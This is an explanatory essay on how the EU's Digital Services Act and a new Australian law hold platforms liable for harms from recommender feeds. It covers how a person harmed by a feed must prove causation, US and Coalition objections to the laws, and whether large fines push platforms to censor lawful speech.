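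In Europe, a company sued over its ranking system can argue that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks protect society as a whole and give individuals no claim. Article 54, the DSA's compensation provision, favours claimants because it refers to obligations under the DSA without excluding any, but they must still prove that the breach caused their own loss. Bits of Freedom did not have to prove loss in its case against Meta because it sought a better feed control for users rather than damages.

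A national court may not contradict an earlier Commission decision, so if the Commission finds that a platform failed to manage a risk, a later claimant can rely on that finding and concentrate on proving the harm.

In the EU's external complaints system, certified dispute bodies hear only complaints about content moderation, such as a platform's decision to remove or demote a post, and their decisions are not binding. A parent who thinks a recommender system has harmed a child would have to complain to the national coordinator or go to court.

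### What a person harmed by a feed must prove

The eSafety Commissioner can seek a penalty without showing that a feed made anyone ill. A person seeking compensation has to show that the company breached its duty and that the breach caused them a harm the law recognises.

Suppose a 17-year-old user of the hypothetical platform that raised the weight on watch time develops an eating disorder and sues. If the breach was raising that weight, the court has to compare what happened with what would have happened under the old weight. Evidence that the app recommended hundreds of diet videos isn't enough, because it would have recommended some under the old weight too.

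The choice of breach also affects whether a claimant can prove causation. A company that never wrote a risk assessment has clearly broken a rule, but to link that breach to an eating disorder, the claimant would need to show that a proper assessment would have led the company to change the feed.

Evidence about a whole group may be strong and still fail to prove any one person's case. Suppose 100,000 teenagers used the app under each weight, and a good experiment showed that 4% of them would develop an eating disorder under the old weight and 5% under the new one. The change therefore caused about 1,000 extra cases, and 5,000 people have the disorder. If nothing distinguishes the extra cases from the others, the chance that the change caused any particular one is

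(5,000 − 4,000) ÷ 5,000 = 20%.

Civil courts ask whether the breach was more likely than not a cause, so a 20% chance is too low. On the group figures alone, all 5,000 claimants could lose even though the company had harmed about 1,000 of them. The group figures alone would be enough only if the new weight more than doubled the risk, from 4% to over 8%. Australia's High Court took a similar approach in 2010, when it rejected a claim over a smoker's lung cancer because the evidence did not show that asbestos exposure was probably a cause.

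The calculation is too pessimistic about some claimants. The new weight may have made an existing disorder worse, which also counts as harm. A teenage claimant's records might show that they had never watched a diet video before the change, watched 40 a night afterwards and became ill two months later. A company will look for other explanations in the same records. The teenager may have searched for diet videos first, so that the recommender system was responding to the illness, or may have seen similar material on another app.

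Companies can also cite the trial on X that found no significant effect on wellbeing, but its participants were adults. A company's own experiments on teenagers would be far more relevant, and claimants will want the court to order the company to disclose them.

American cases suggest that these problems do not always defeat a lawsuit. Braue reports that in March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed platforms that were dangerous for young people. Meta later agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle a case brought by several US states over features aimed at young users. Neither result is a reliable guide to what an Australian court would do, because a settlement does not prove causation and most Australian civil cases are decided by a judge without a jury.

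People cannot use the new right to sue over breaches that occur before the duty begins. Anyone harmed by feeds before then will have to use older laws, such as negligence.

### The case against the laws

The Coalition voted against the Australian law. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, called it "authoritarian" and "a blank check for political censorship", and promised to repeal it if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News. Repeal would also have to pass the Senate, where the Greens and Labor may still be able to block it. By the election, the duty would have applied for only a few months, and hardly any lawsuits would have finished. Companies that expect repeal have a reason to put off expensive redesigns.

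The Liberal Party of Australia had objected to the September draft in more detail, saying that the minister could define new harms, including lawful material, and that tests such as "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality" were too vague. It also predicted that services would remove borderline posts to avoid the regulator. Wells had conceded in a television interview that the decision about what counted as a new serious harm "would ultimately be made by me".

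The American objections concern both free speech and trade. The White House grouped the proposed penalties with digital services taxes, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House warns Australia over social media algorithm rules carrying A$109M fines*. Later in September, the US government asked for changes to the opt-out from algorithmic feeds, saying it would affect American technology companies, according to The Queenslander's *‘Censorship’: US urges overhaul to social media laws* (2026). The day before the final vote, the US ambassador, David Brat, said the law would burden American companies disproportionately and that its "vaguely defined 'harms'" and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech.

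The EU has faced stronger pressure from the United States. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs and other responses to foreign rules and fines that the administration considered unfair to American companies. After the Commission fined X in December 2025, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies. The State Department then barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who led early enforcement of the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

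The Commission condemned the travel bans and said the EU had a sovereign right to regulate its own market. It says the DSA applies equally to every company operating in the EU. Its record partly supports this, since it has also brought cases against the Chinese-owned TikTok, Temu and AliExpress and designated the German company Zalando. American companies bear much of the burden mainly because they own so many of the largest platforms.

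The same is broadly true in Australia, where the 5% limit applies regardless of nationality. Brat has a better argument about the exemption for small businesses, which will mostly help local firms. But the government says it exempted small businesses because they pose little risk, and its example is a café's website, which does not compete with Instagram. Australia also said in September that it saw no risk to its relationship with the United States (Jose, 2026, *Australia sees no threat to US ties after White House criticism*).

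Australian ministers defend the law mainly as a product safety measure. "If you build it, you should be responsible for its risks," Wells said. In *Interview with Ross Solly, Canberra Breakfast, ABC Radio* (Treasury Ministers, 2026), Andrew Leigh, a minister in the Treasury portfolio, was asked where to draw the line on free speech and pointed to the choice between an algorithmic feed and posts from friends and family. His answer is a good defence of the feed choice, which removes no posts and lets each user decide, but it does not address the free speech concern about the duty to protect people from harmful material.

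### Do the laws censor lawful speech?

Critics are right that both laws affect some lawful speech. The DSA defines illegal content by reference to other EU and national laws and does not require platforms to remove lawful posts. But very large platforms must reduce risks to elections, public health and minors' wellbeing, and lawful posts can contribute to all of these risks. In Australia, the duty to protect children covers pornography and material that encourages disordered eating, much of which is legal for adults to publish.

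The "blank cheque" charge was much stronger against the draft than against the law Parliament passed, which no longer gives the minister the power to classify new online harms. The protections for journalism, religious material and harm-reduction advice also address part of the Coalition's criticism, and the Senate committee's report discusses all three. Legislators also tightened the definition of content hostile to women. Wells said the law was "not about disagreeing with feminism".

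The minister keeps some influence through other powers. The draft let the minister exempt a single named service, which a future government could use to reward a friendly platform or pressure a critical one. It also let the minister add design features to the list, although a rule about autoplay applies equally to videos from the government's supporters and its critics. The open category of material that may seriously harm children is harder to assess. A court would ultimately decide its meaning, but a company may remove posts long before any court considers them.

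In the EU, changing the four groups of systemic risk would take new legislation. The Commission still influences how platforms deal with those risks, because it writes guidelines and decides whom to investigate. In a serious crisis, if the board of national coordinators recommends it, the Commission can also require very large platforms to assess how their services contribute to the threat and to take measures against it. These measures can last up to three months and be extended once for up to three more.

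The critics' best remaining argument is that large fines give platforms an incentive to remove too much content. Mallesons also raised the possible chilling effect on free expression. Suppose a borderline post earns a platform 10 cents, and leaving it up adds a one-in-ten-billion chance of an A$15 billion fine, roughly the new maximum for Meta. The expected cost of keeping the post is A$1.50, so a company that considers only money would remove it.

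Regulators are supposed to punish failures of a whole system, so one borderline post should not change the chance of a fine. The Australian standard of what is reasonably practicable also lets a company defend a sensible policy that misses some harmful material. But a cautious compliance team might not rely on that, particularly when users can also sue. The Australian law seems to impose no comparable penalty for deleting a lawful post.

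The DSA gives users more protection against the suppression of lawful posts. Platforms must consider freedom of expression when they enforce their terms, and users can appeal a removal or demotion to the platform and then to a dispute body. These rights are of little use when a platform treats a demotion as ordinary ranking. Australia's new ombudsman could offer similar protection if it hears complaints from people whose lawful posts are suppressed as well as from people harmed by what they see.
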